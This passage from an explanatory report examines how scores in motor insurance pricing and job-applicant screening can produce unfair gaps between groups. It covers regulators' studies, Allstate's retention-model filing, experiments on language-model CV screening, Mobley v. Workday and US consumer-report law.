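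An insurers' trade group replied that its members don't collect data on race, but insurers can discriminate by proxy without such data. California's insurance regulator objected, more convincingly, that one insurer's losses in an area may differ a lot from the industry average. ProPublica found one filing, from Nationwide, that gave the insurer's own losses. When ProPublica used those figures, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%. This supports ProPublica's case, but only for one insurer in one state.

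Chance could also have produced some of the gaps. Three or five years of payouts in one ZIP code are a noisy measure of its risk. If minority areas have higher claims in the long run, matching areas on recent payouts will tend to pair minority areas that had a lucky few years with white areas that had an unlucky few. An insurer that priced both for their long-run risk would then appear to discriminate. The investigation is good evidence that premiums did not follow recent industry payouts, but weaker evidence that any one insurer overcharged relative to its own costs.

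In research published in 2022, the British charity Citizens Advice used mystery shoppers to request quotes for invented customers of different ethnicities in eight postcodes. According to Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market*, the customers' ethnicity made no significant difference to the price, but their area did. The charity put the gap between areas at £280 a year and found that 26% of people of colour lived in the affected areas, compared with 2% of white people. If everyone in those areas paid an extra £280, the formula above would give an average gap of about £67 between the two groups nationally.

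British insurers replied that they did not use ethnicity to set prices and that the research was exploratory and could not identify the cause, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*. Eight postcodes are too few to separate ethnicity from other differences between areas. The charity's 2024 report, *Popping the Bonnet*, used the actual premiums of 20,495 people who had sought debt advice. It found a gap of £307 after allowing for sex, age, income and disability, but it had no data on claims or location, and people in debt may not be typical drivers.

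The largest British study comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 6.1 million policies. The insurers that supplied the original data held 57% of the motor market. The researchers matched each policy to the ethnic mix of its neighbourhood, an area of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then compared premiums after allowing for the insurer's forecast of claims, the customer's age, the type of policy and whether the area was urban.

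| Place | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Difference left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

In Luton, the difference before these adjustments was almost £300. The remaining £28 was statistically significant, and the researchers suggested that it might reflect operating costs or an extra charge for uncertainty where insurers have little data. The difference by age was much larger after the same adjustments, with people aged 66 to 70 paying about £160 less than those aged 17 to 24.

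The adjustment's main weakness is that it relies on the insurers' own forecasts. If those forecasts exaggerated claims in minority areas, the method would count the resulting overcharge as risk. Barakov and colleagues checked the forecasts against actual claims and found that the two rose broadly together. But 53% of the actual figures were missing or zero, so they could not use them to rerun the main analysis. The premium comparison also held the insurer and type of policy constant, so it would miss any gap that arose because people in some areas ended up with more expensive insurers.

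Despite these limits, the study is better evidence on Britain than the earlier research, because only this study has data on both premiums and claims. It suggests that claims explain most of the gap in premiums between neighbourhoods. It doesn't explain why the claims are higher, and it can't show whether neighbours of different ethnicities pay different prices.

### A gap without district pricing

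Washington, D.C., bans insurers from charging by district, yet DISB found a large racial gap in premiums. It studied 2019 to 2021 data from the city's motor insurers on policies covering one car and one driver. White drivers paid $705 a year on average, Hispanic drivers $849 and Black drivers $1,031. After DISB allowed for age, driving record, the age of the car, amount of cover and other factors, the gap between Black and white drivers fell only from $326 to $271.

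DISB could not identify the cause, but it named several likely proxies on which it had no data. Insurers may use credit-based scores and give discounts to homeowners, people with several policies and those who can pay for the whole year at once. Each of these practices favours wealthier people, who are more likely to be white. The discounts also tend to compound, so 10% discounts for owning a home, holding a second policy and paying in advance together reduce a $1,000 premium to $729.

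However, for every $100 of premiums, insurers paid out $60 in claims on Black drivers' policies and $36 on white drivers'. Black drivers' average losses were 2.38 times those of white drivers, a wider gap than in premiums. By the standard of actuarial fairness, Black drivers as a group were undercharged relative to white drivers. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry quickly said the study cleared it.

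The group averages don't show whether an individual driver's premium is fair. More than 80% of drivers in every group made no claim, so a careful Black driver who rents her home could still pay too much. The $271 does not measure overcharging either, because DISB lacked enough claims history to adjust for past claims. The study shows that banning one proxy can leave a large gap, but not how much of the remaining gap is unfair.

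DISB proposed a "balancing test" for future use, under which an insurer could keep a factor if its value in predicting claims outweighed its role as a proxy for race. DISB has not worked out how to weigh the two.

### When a marketing score enters the premium

*Price optimisation* also uses a score that predicts how likely a customer is to leave if the price goes up. A marketing department might use the same score to decide who needs a discount. Suppose two drivers each pay £450 and each have expected claims of £400, and the insurer is considering whether to raise both premiums to £500.

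| Driver | Chance of staying at £450 | Chance of staying at £500 | Expected profit at £450 | Expected profit at £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely compares prices | 90% | 80% | £45 | £80 |
| Compares prices every year | 90% | 40% | £45 | £40 |

If two drivers carry the same risk but one rarely compares prices, the insurer earns more by raising only that driver's price. This is not actuarially fair on any definition. That driver may be someone with cancer who has no time to shop around, an example that the law professor Daniel Schwarcz gave The Markup.

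The clearest view of the practice comes from a plan that the insurer Allstate filed in Maryland in 2013. Allstate's new risk model gave many customers a very different premium from the one they were paying. The company proposed to move customers only part of the way to their new premiums at first, using a "retention model" that predicted how they would react to a change. Maryland's regulator asked for more detail, and Allstate supplied figures for 92,792 policies, which reporters at The Markup and Consumer Reports analysed in 2020.

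The reporters found that whether a customer faced a large rise depended mainly on how much they already paid. Two 32-year-old men in the same county were both due a rise of about 22% under the new risk model. One was paying $2,617 for six months and would have paid 20% more, while the other was paying $814 and would have paid 4.8% more. The reporters could not inspect the retention model, but a simple set of rules based mainly on the current premium and the change due correctly sorted more than 99% of customers into small rises, large rises and cuts.

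Only about 2% of customers faced a large rise under Allstate's plan, although the reporters called the result a "suckers list" of big spenders. Many of that 2% would still have paid less than the new risk model indicated. Far more customers would have missed discounts. By Allstate's own calculation, over half of its customers were paying too much, typically by $150 for six months, and the plan would typically have cut their premiums by $1.92. The missed discounts would have totalled more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

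Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014 as unfairly discriminatory, and it never took effect there. Allstate said it had wanted to "minimize customer disruption", and it called the reporting misleading because nobody had paid the prices. Still, The Markup found filings in ten other states that mentioned retention models, without enough detail to tell whether the models worked the same way. By 2020, at least 18 states and Washington, D.C., had issued statements prohibiting price optimisation.

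The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) later reported similar allegations in California, which Allstate denied. A class action there ended in a $25 million settlement covering more than 1.2 million policyholders, according to Tycko & Zavareei's *$25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance Pricing*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The settlement averages about $21 per policyholder before legal fees and does not establish whether the allegations were true.

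Britain has restricted the most common form of price optimisation. Since January 2022, the FCA has barred home and motor insurers from quoting a renewing customer more than they would quote the same person as a new customer. An insurer that used to attract people at £350 and renew them at £450 now has to choose one price. Loyal customers gain, while people who switched every year lose some of their bargains. The rule covers only the difference between the same customer's renewal and new-customer prices, so an insurer can still add a larger margin for one new customer than for another with the same risk.

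### Tracking and shopping

Scores based on driving data can satisfy people on both sides of the fairness argument, because drivers control how hard they brake. But a discount for accepting a tracker can turn into a penalty for refusing one. Suppose an insurer covers the five groups with expected claims of £200 to £600, and charges drivers with trackers their own expected claims and everyone else the average for those who refuse. At first the average is £400, so the two safest groups accept. That raises the average for the rest to £500, so the £400 group accepts too. Eventually only the riskiest group still refuses. A driver from the safest group who objects to tracking would then pay £600 instead of £200.

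Economists call this *unravelling*. Most drivers can still buy cover without a tracker, so the market has not fully unravelled, but each driver who accepts one makes refusal a little more expensive for the others. DISB called for a review of how insurers use tracking data, partly because a score based on driving may still correlate with race. A nurse who works nights, for example, can't avoid the late-night trips that such scores may count against her.

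Refusing also doesn't protect people if the company ignores the refusal. In February 2026, four people sued Allstate, alleging that its website shared visitors' data with other companies even after they had opted out of advertising tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *Allstate Hit With Suit Over ‘Deceptive’ Website Cookie Banner* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

Shopping data is harder to guard against because shoppers may never learn that an insurer can see it. The FTC named no insurer that had used the "Diabetes Interest" segment, but if one did, the woman who buys sugar-free biscuits for her father would have no reason to connect them with her own premium. If she knew of the link, she might pay cash or leave him to do his own shopping. Someone with early symptoms of diabetes who knew of it might put off buying a glucose meter. Gennady Stolyarov, an actuary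 at Nevada's insurance regulator, told The Markup that an "innocuous decision" in another part of life could lead to "a cascade of financial consequences".

### Colorado's unfinished test

Colorado's SB 21-169, passed in 2021, covers insurers that use *external consumer data*, which includes credit scores and purchasing habits, and models built on such data. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *SB21-169 and Life Insurance* (2023) says the law aims to prevent unfair discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The law treats a worse outcome for a protected group as unfair when it exceeds what losses and costs reasonably explain, so it does not ban every gap between groups. In the £100 row of the district example, that excess would be the remaining £120.

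Colorado first introduced management rules, under which insurers must document how they choose and monitor external data and models, and must guard against unfair discrimination. The rules have applied to life insurers since November 2023 and were extended to motor and health insurers in October 2025, according to InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025).

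The numerical test has moved more slowly. In September 2023, the state published a draft regulation for life insurers, which Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023) summarised. Insurers generally don't record race, so under the draft they would have inferred it from a person's first name, surname and address, using a statistical method called BIFSG, and then compared approvals and premiums across the inferred groups.

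DISB used the same method, which relies on Bayes' theorem:

P(race | names, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race) × P(first name | race).

Suppose everyone is either Black or white, and half the people with a customer's surname are Black. If Black people are three times as likely as white people to live in his block, the odds that he is Black become 3 to 1. If his first name is also twice as common among white people, the odds fall to 3 to 2, a probability of 60%.

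DISB gave each person the most likely label, so this man would count as Black despite a 40% chance of being white. Such errors can hide discrimination. If 20% of the labels are wrong in each of two groups, and the errors are unrelated to price, a true price gap of £100 appears as £60. But the errors may well be related to price, because both the inferred race and the premium can depend on the address. A white customer in a mostly Black district might count as Black and also pay the district charge, which would exaggerate the gap.

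More than five years after the law passed, the test remains unfinished. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that in June 2026 the state reissued a waiver for life, motor and health insurers. Until the state adopts testing rules, they don't have to describe any numerical testing for unfair discrimination in their annual reports. They must still follow the management rules, but the regulator has no common measure for comparing one insurer's gaps with another's.

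### The EU authority's opinion

In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued guidance on AI to national supervisors. Its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* explains how existing insurance law applies to AI and creates no new rules (DLA Piper, *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management*, 2025).

EIOPA's draft opinion on AI left out systems that the EU AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, according to a summary by Europe's actuarial association (AAE, *Consultation on EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance and risk management*, 2025). The Act's high-risk list covers life and health insurance pricing, so the opinion matters most for motor and home insurance.

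The opinion's most practical part may be its annex on documentation. Burning Cost (2026), a blog about insurance pricing, calls the annex the closest any regulator has come to publishing a worked example of what insurers should record about a non-life pricing model. The blog also predicts that the opinion will affect Britain, because groups such as AXA and Allianz will probably apply the same internal rules there. A good record would show a supervisor that an insurer had used a shopping segment or a retention score. But the opinion sets out principles instead of a numerical limit, so supervisors in two countries could read the same record and disagree about whether the premium gap was acceptable.

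## What harms arise when scores rank job applicants?

An insurer can accept a high-risk driver and charge her more, but an employer with one vacancy has to reject all but one applicant. Most applicants would be rejected however the employer chose, so someone wrongly rejected because of a score can't tell whether she lost to a better candidate. The employer can't tell either, because it never sees how she would have done the job.

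### Where scores enter hiring

Scores affect hiring before anyone applies, because a platform's predictions help determine who sees a job advertisement. Employers then use scores to find candidates to approach (*sourcing*) and to screen and rank applicants. Workday, a US company, says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Its Fetch feature finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider, and Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the CV and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

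A ranking only puts applications in order, but it can have the same effect as a screen, which removes some applications before a recruiter reads them. If she has time to read only the top 50 of 500, the applicant in 51st place does no better than one the software rejected.

Some employers also give applicants tests of ability or personality. Background checks on criminal records, past jobs and, where the law allows, credit history usually come last. Few candidates remain by then, so mistakes affect fewer people but harm each of them more. For example, a candidate can lose a job she had nearly won because the employer matched her to the conviction of a stranger with the same name.

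### Predicting who will be a good employee

A lender can train a model on whether past borrowers repaid. Employers have no equally clear record of who was a good employee, so the developer of a hiring model has to choose some other measure as the target variable.

| Possible target variable | Problem |
|---|---|
| Whether recruiters invited similar applicants | Repeats the recruiters' preferences |
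| Managers' ratings | Depend on the manager as well as the worker |
| Time in the job | People also leave because of low pay, illness or a better offer |
| Sales | Depend on the territory and the product |

If past recruiters invited 20% of men and 10% of equally qualified women to interview, a model that predicted invitations perfectly would rate men twice as likely as women to be invited. More data of the same kind would make the model's estimate of that difference more precise, not remove it. The other three targets have a different problem, because employers can record them only for people they hired. A company that has never hired anyone without a degree can't learn from its own records how people without degrees perform.

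*Validation*, in hiring, means gathering evidence that a score relates to the work. For some jobs the test can be a sample of the work itself, such as a typing test for a typist. Otherwise, the employer can compare applicants' scores with their later performance and calculate the correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the score is useless and 1 if it is perfect. If scores and performance are both normally distributed, and the employer shortlists everyone above a threshold *t*, the shortlist's average performance is

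*r* × φ(*t*) / (1 − Φ(*t*))

standard deviations above that of all applicants, where φ is the height of the normal curve. For a shortlist of the top 20%, the fraction is 1.40. A score with a correlation of 0.3 therefore raises average performance by 0.42 standard deviations, which is a useful gain, but about a third of the people on the shortlist are still worse than the average applicant. A score with no correlation would produce an equally neat ranking, with half the shortlist below average.

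A match between a CV and a job posting doesn't by itself show that the applicant will do the job well. Workday told a court that it does not "assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success in a role". If so, a "strong" grade describes how much the CV and the posting overlap, and each employer would still need to find out whether people with more overlap do the job better. Employers would need to check this separately for each job, because a result for accountants may not hold for nurses.

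### Experiments on language models that screen CVs

In the largest recent experiment, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method that economists use on human recruiters. They took about 6,000 real US postings for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen language models, told to act as a hiring manager, answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs.

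| Model | Released | Gap in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favour of White names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favour of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | None detectable |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None detectable |

Of the thirteen newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names. Two more favoured them by margins that chance could explain, given the number of tests, and four showed no detectable gap. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with results favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

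The apparent change over time depends on a single model from 2023. The test also resembled a hasty first screening more than a careful reading. The models saw the job's title, employer, location and date, and the researchers turned off the GPT-5 models' step-by-step reasoning.

A small average gap can hide many changed answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name, so most of the differences cancelled out in the average, though each would still affect an applicant. Some of the differences may have had nothing to do with race, since the study had no control pairs with two names from the same group, and Yang and colleagues found that harmless rewording can also change a model's decision.

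In one test, models estimated lower pay for women than for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,484 CVs from a public collection twelve identities, combining two genders with six racial or ethnic groups. They changed the name, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive words but kept the employment record the same. Five models, most of them older, then estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of £30,000, that is about £290 to £850 a year.

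Part of this gap came from the descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead" for men and "empathetic" and "people manager" for women. When the researchers made the descriptions identical, male names, titles and pronouns still raised estimates in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer that tested only who got an interview could miss a gap in the offers.

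The wording of an employer's job advertisement can also change the result. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while language about cultural fit did the reverse. Two buyers of the same product could therefore get opposite biases if they word their advertisements differently.

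Findings from 2025 were just as mixed. In one study that Keita and colleagues summarise, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* reports gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, favouring Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran later found no significant gaps. Results also depend on how a test signals identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers.

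The best-known older result comes from a 2024 study by Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan. They tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%. A "case" was a statistical comparison for one model and one occupation, so the result doesn't mean, as people often assume, that White applicants won 85% of individual contests. The study was good evidence about those three models, but later studies show that an employer can't assume its own model has the same bias, or that it has none. The employer has to test the exact model, instructions and advertisement it uses.

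### Are human recruiters any better?

Recruiters also discriminate, so a fair test compares a score with the recruiters it would replace. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Another review found that discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive candidates was at least as severe.

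The study that Gao and colleagues adapted sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points overall and by 1.6 points after the researchers accounted for the employer and occupation. Eleven of the thirteen newer language models had racial gaps smaller than 1.6 points, in either direction, so most of them look fairer on this measure than the human recruiters did.

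The comparison is rough because the same percentage-point gap is proportionally larger when the approval rate is lower. A two-point drop removes one reply in ten if 20% of applicants get a reply, but only one in 45 if 90% do. The human study also tested real companies, whereas the models followed one set of instructions that the researchers wrote.

Neither experiment measured who would have done the job better. An employer could find out by randomly assigning applicants to be selected by either a recruiter or the score, then comparing how each group's hires perform. It should also test the two together, since few employers would use the score alone, and the doctors in the hospital study corrected very little of their score's bias.

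### Health, pregnancy and personality

A CV can reveal an applicant's demographic identity even without a name. The pain-management paper cites research in which nine language models inferred it from the prose of CVs with identifying details removed. CVs can also reveal information about health. In a study that Keita and colleagues describe, GPT-4 ranked a CV lower when it included awards related to disability.

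Gaps in a work history are a likely proxy for illness. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 have had a serious illness. Gaps appear on the CVs of 60 of those 100 and 90 of the other 900. An employer that uses a score to reject everyone with a gap would turn away 60% of the people who have been seriously ill and 10% of the rest, even though the score contains no health data. Most of the people rejected (90 of 150) would never have been seriously ill. The woman who shops for her diabetic father could be one of them if she once took a year off to look after him.

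Maternity leave can create the same kind of gap. A model trained to predict who will stay in a job might also give lower scores to women whose CVs resemble those of past employees who left after having a child. An employer using such a model could put these women at a disadvantage without buying a broker's pregnancy segment.

Personality tests raise the same problem more directly. A question about mood may detect a symptom of depression rather than anything the job requires. An employer could defend such a question if the answers predicted job performance. Without evidence that they do, the employer may be excluding people because of their health and gaining nothing.

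### When many employers use one product

One employer's mistake matters less if other employers judge the applicant differently. Suppose ten employers each shortlist 20% of the same applicants, who all start with an equal chance. If the employers choose independently, 0.8¹⁰ of the applicants, or about 11%, are on no shortlist. If all ten use the same ranking, the same 20% fill every shortlist and the other 80% are on none, although the total number of places is the same.

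Most employers probably fall somewhere in between. The middle rows of the table assume that each employer's score combines a part that all ten share with a part unique to that employer, both normally distributed.

| Correlation between any two employers' scores | Applicants on no shortlist |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 1 | 80% |

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that employers can lose out too. Each may sensibly adopt the same algorithm because it is more accurate than its own recruiters, yet together they may hire worse people than if they had all kept their recruiters. For example, an algorithm might overlook an outstanding candidate 20% of the time and a recruiter 30% of the time. Two employers that share the algorithm would both miss her 20% of the time, while two that rely on separate recruiters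 would both miss her only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the effect on individuals by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example with ten employers, this ratio is 0.80/0.107, or about 7.5. In their experiments, training models on the same data reliably increased this kind of shared failure, while building them on the same base model had mixed results.

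Later measurements suggest that buying from different sellers may not solve the problem. Connor Toups and colleagues (2023) found that commercial systems that process text, images and speech often all failed on the same cases. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. This evidence comes mostly from test questions and simulations, so we can't tell from it how many real applicants the same error has shut out.

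The 80% figure is an extreme case. Employers want different skills, and one product can rank the same people differently for different jobs. Someone on all ten shortlists can accept only one job, so the other employers would have to go further down the list. Employers can also agree for good reason, since ten good recruiters would all reject an unqualified surgeon. The harm comes from errors that employers share. The 11% figure isn't a fair estimate for human recruiters either, because people share prejudices too. Someone whom most recruiters dislike for the same bad reason might do better with a score.

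### Mobley v. Workday

The leading lawsuit over these harms is against Workday, a seller of hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. In one case, he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. In another, Hewlett Packard rejected him for a role that matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He argues that the software could infer his race from his degree at Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation in 1995. He also alleges that the personality tests some employers required disadvantaged people with depression.

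Federal discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional part of hiring to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this. The maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

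Lin defended her reading with a hypothetical seller that secretly screens out everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without the agent theory the seller would apparently escape liability too. But she dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because Mobley had offered no supporting facts. She also rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. The claims of disparate impact by race, age and disability went ahead.

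In May 2025, Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, which others can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The software must also have passed that result to the employer or automatically rejected the applicant. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The standard at this stage was low, and the order only let the plaintiffs notify others. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

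Workday argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact, a view that two federal appeals courts share, as HR Dive reported. Judge Lin ruled against the company in 2026 and in July refused to let it appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the law can apply wherever the applicants live, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, may argue that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as a proxy for disability. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer, because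 the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions on behalf of far more people. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce old biases, which Workday disputes, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday's general defence, quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), is that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That would be a good defence against a claim of intentional discrimination but a weaker one against a claim of disparate impact, which can arise when qualifications act as proxies for protected traits.

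On 10 November, Workday opposed the class actions and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It says its customers switch the features on, configure them and decide whom to reject. Two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. If settings vary widely between employers, the software is less like the single shared ranking in the example, and a common effect will be harder to prove.

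Mobley's run of rejections is weaker evidence than it appears. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, the chance that 100 independent applications would all fail is about one in 2,700. But if the jobs he applied for were more competitive and he had a 2% chance at each, the chance of 100 failures rises to 13%. His applications also weren't independent, since a CV that one recruiter dislikes may put off others. Getting no interviews would be more unusual than getting no offers.

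Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, both from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This counts against the idea that the features caused most of the rejections. But the features could still have had a smaller effect, which would be hard to detect among people whom nearly every employer turned down.

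A better test would compare the pass rates of older and younger applicants at employers that had the features on with those at similar employers that had them off. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and that their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. In 2025, Lin suggested using graduation years to identify people over 40 who could join the case, and graduation years might also make this comparison possible. She is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027. A separate lawsuit against Eightfold, another seller of hiring software, relies on consumer-report law instead.

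## How does United States law sort the uses of a score?

US law distinguishes between uses of a score mainly through the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, rather than through a single list of high-risk scores. The Act imposes duties on companies that supply information about people for decisions on credit, insurance or employment, but it usually doesn't apply when a company sells the same information for advertising. Some states have recently adopted their own rules for particular kinds of decision, and the federal government has tried to limit these state rules.

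### When is a score a consumer report?

The FCRA applies to *consumer reports*. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, which began a 2026 lawsuit over hiring scores, quotes the full definition. A score is a consumer report only if it meets all three parts of that definition.

The score must be about a person's credit or their "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". This covers almost anything a data broker sells. The "Diabetes Interest" label easily qualifies, because a person's purchases are part of their mode of living.

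It must also come from a *consumer reporting agency*, such as a credit bureau. These companies regularly assemble or evaluate information about people, usually for a fee, to supply consumer reports to others. The Act exempts what a shop tells another employer about a former cashier's behavior, because the shop is only passing on its own experience.

Finally, someone must use the information, expect to use it or have collected it for use as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for personal credit or insurance, employment, or a few other things the Act lists. Employment includes promotion and retention as well as hiring.

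The purpose for which data was collected can matter as much as its latest use. In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), a credit bureau had sold marketers lists of people drawn from its credit files. A federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that the lists were consumer reports because lenders used the same facts to judge applicants. The bureau therefore could not sell them for ordinary marketing. Under this approach, data collected for lending stays protected when a marketer wants to buy it. That protection may be missing when an insurer wants data that a broker collected for marketing, although this change of use is more likely to hurt someone.

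GAO concluded in 2022 that no federal law expressly governs the creation, sale and use of all consumer scores. Whether a law applies can depend on the data in the score, where the score came from or what the buyer does with it. GAO urged Congress to consider giving people the right to see and correct the data and to learn how companies use their scores. Congress has not done so, and the two newest bills that GAO lists would apply only to digital labour platforms.

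### What the Act requires

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible purpose | Seller | Supply reports only for purposes the Act allows, and check who the buyer is and what it wants them for |
| Accuracy | Seller | Follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy", and leave out most bad news that is more than seven years old |
| Access and dispute | Seller | Show people their information and its sources on request, and investigate what they say is wrong |
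| Notice before getting a report | Employer | Tell the applicant in a separate document and get her permission |
| Notice before a rejection | Employer | Give her a copy of the report and a chance to dispute it |

Before supplying a report for hiring, the seller must also get the employer to certify that it will follow these rules and won't use the report to break discrimination law.

An insurer that charges a customer more because of a report must tell her. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that this duty covers a customer's first premium as well as later increases. The Court measured an increase against what the customer would have paid if the insurer had ignored her credit, not against the best price available. A driver with an average score can therefore miss a large discount without being told that her credit file was the reason.

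These duties would let the woman who shops for her diabetic father ask to see her label and dispute it if a broker sold it to insurers as a consumer report. She would have neither right under the FCRA if the broker sold it only to a biscuit company.

The Act does much less about unfairness between groups. A motor insurer's score can have a disparate impact even if every fact in the credit file it is based on is correct.

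### Spokeo's disclaimer

A seller can't avoid the FCRA just by saying it is not a consumer reporting agency. The FTC took this position in its 2012 case against Spokeo, a website that built profiles of people from social networks and other sources. A profile could include a person's address, age range, hobbies, ethnicity, religion and photographs. According to the FTC, Spokeo marketed the profiles to recruiters from 2008 to 2010, using a dedicated section of its site and the slogan "Explore Beyond the Resume".

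In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency and that customers must not use its profiles for purposes the FCRA covers. But the FTC alleged that Spokeo did nothing to stop existing customers, including those who had joined as recruiters, from continuing to use the profiles for those purposes. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle. No court ruled on the allegations, so the case is better evidence of how the FTC read the Act than of how a judge would have ruled.

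Disclaimers sometimes keep a company from being treated as a consumer reporting agency. Georgia's public health department used a Thomson Reuters records service to check a job applicant, and the service returned a false criminal record. Thomson Reuters had prohibited customers from using the service for hiring. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it intends its information to serve as a consumer report, and that Thomson Reuters had no such intent.

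The two outcomes are consistent. Spokeo had invited recruiters to use its product, so it had reason to expect that they would use it for hiring. But the Georgia applicant, who suffered the kind of harm the FCRA is meant to prevent, had no claim against the seller under the Act because the buyer had broken the seller's rules.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and Morgan Stanley, sells software that ranks job applicants. On 20 January 2026, two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in a California state court. They claim that its scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold supplied them without the safeguards that the FCRA and a similar California law require. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, they don't have to prove that the software is biased.

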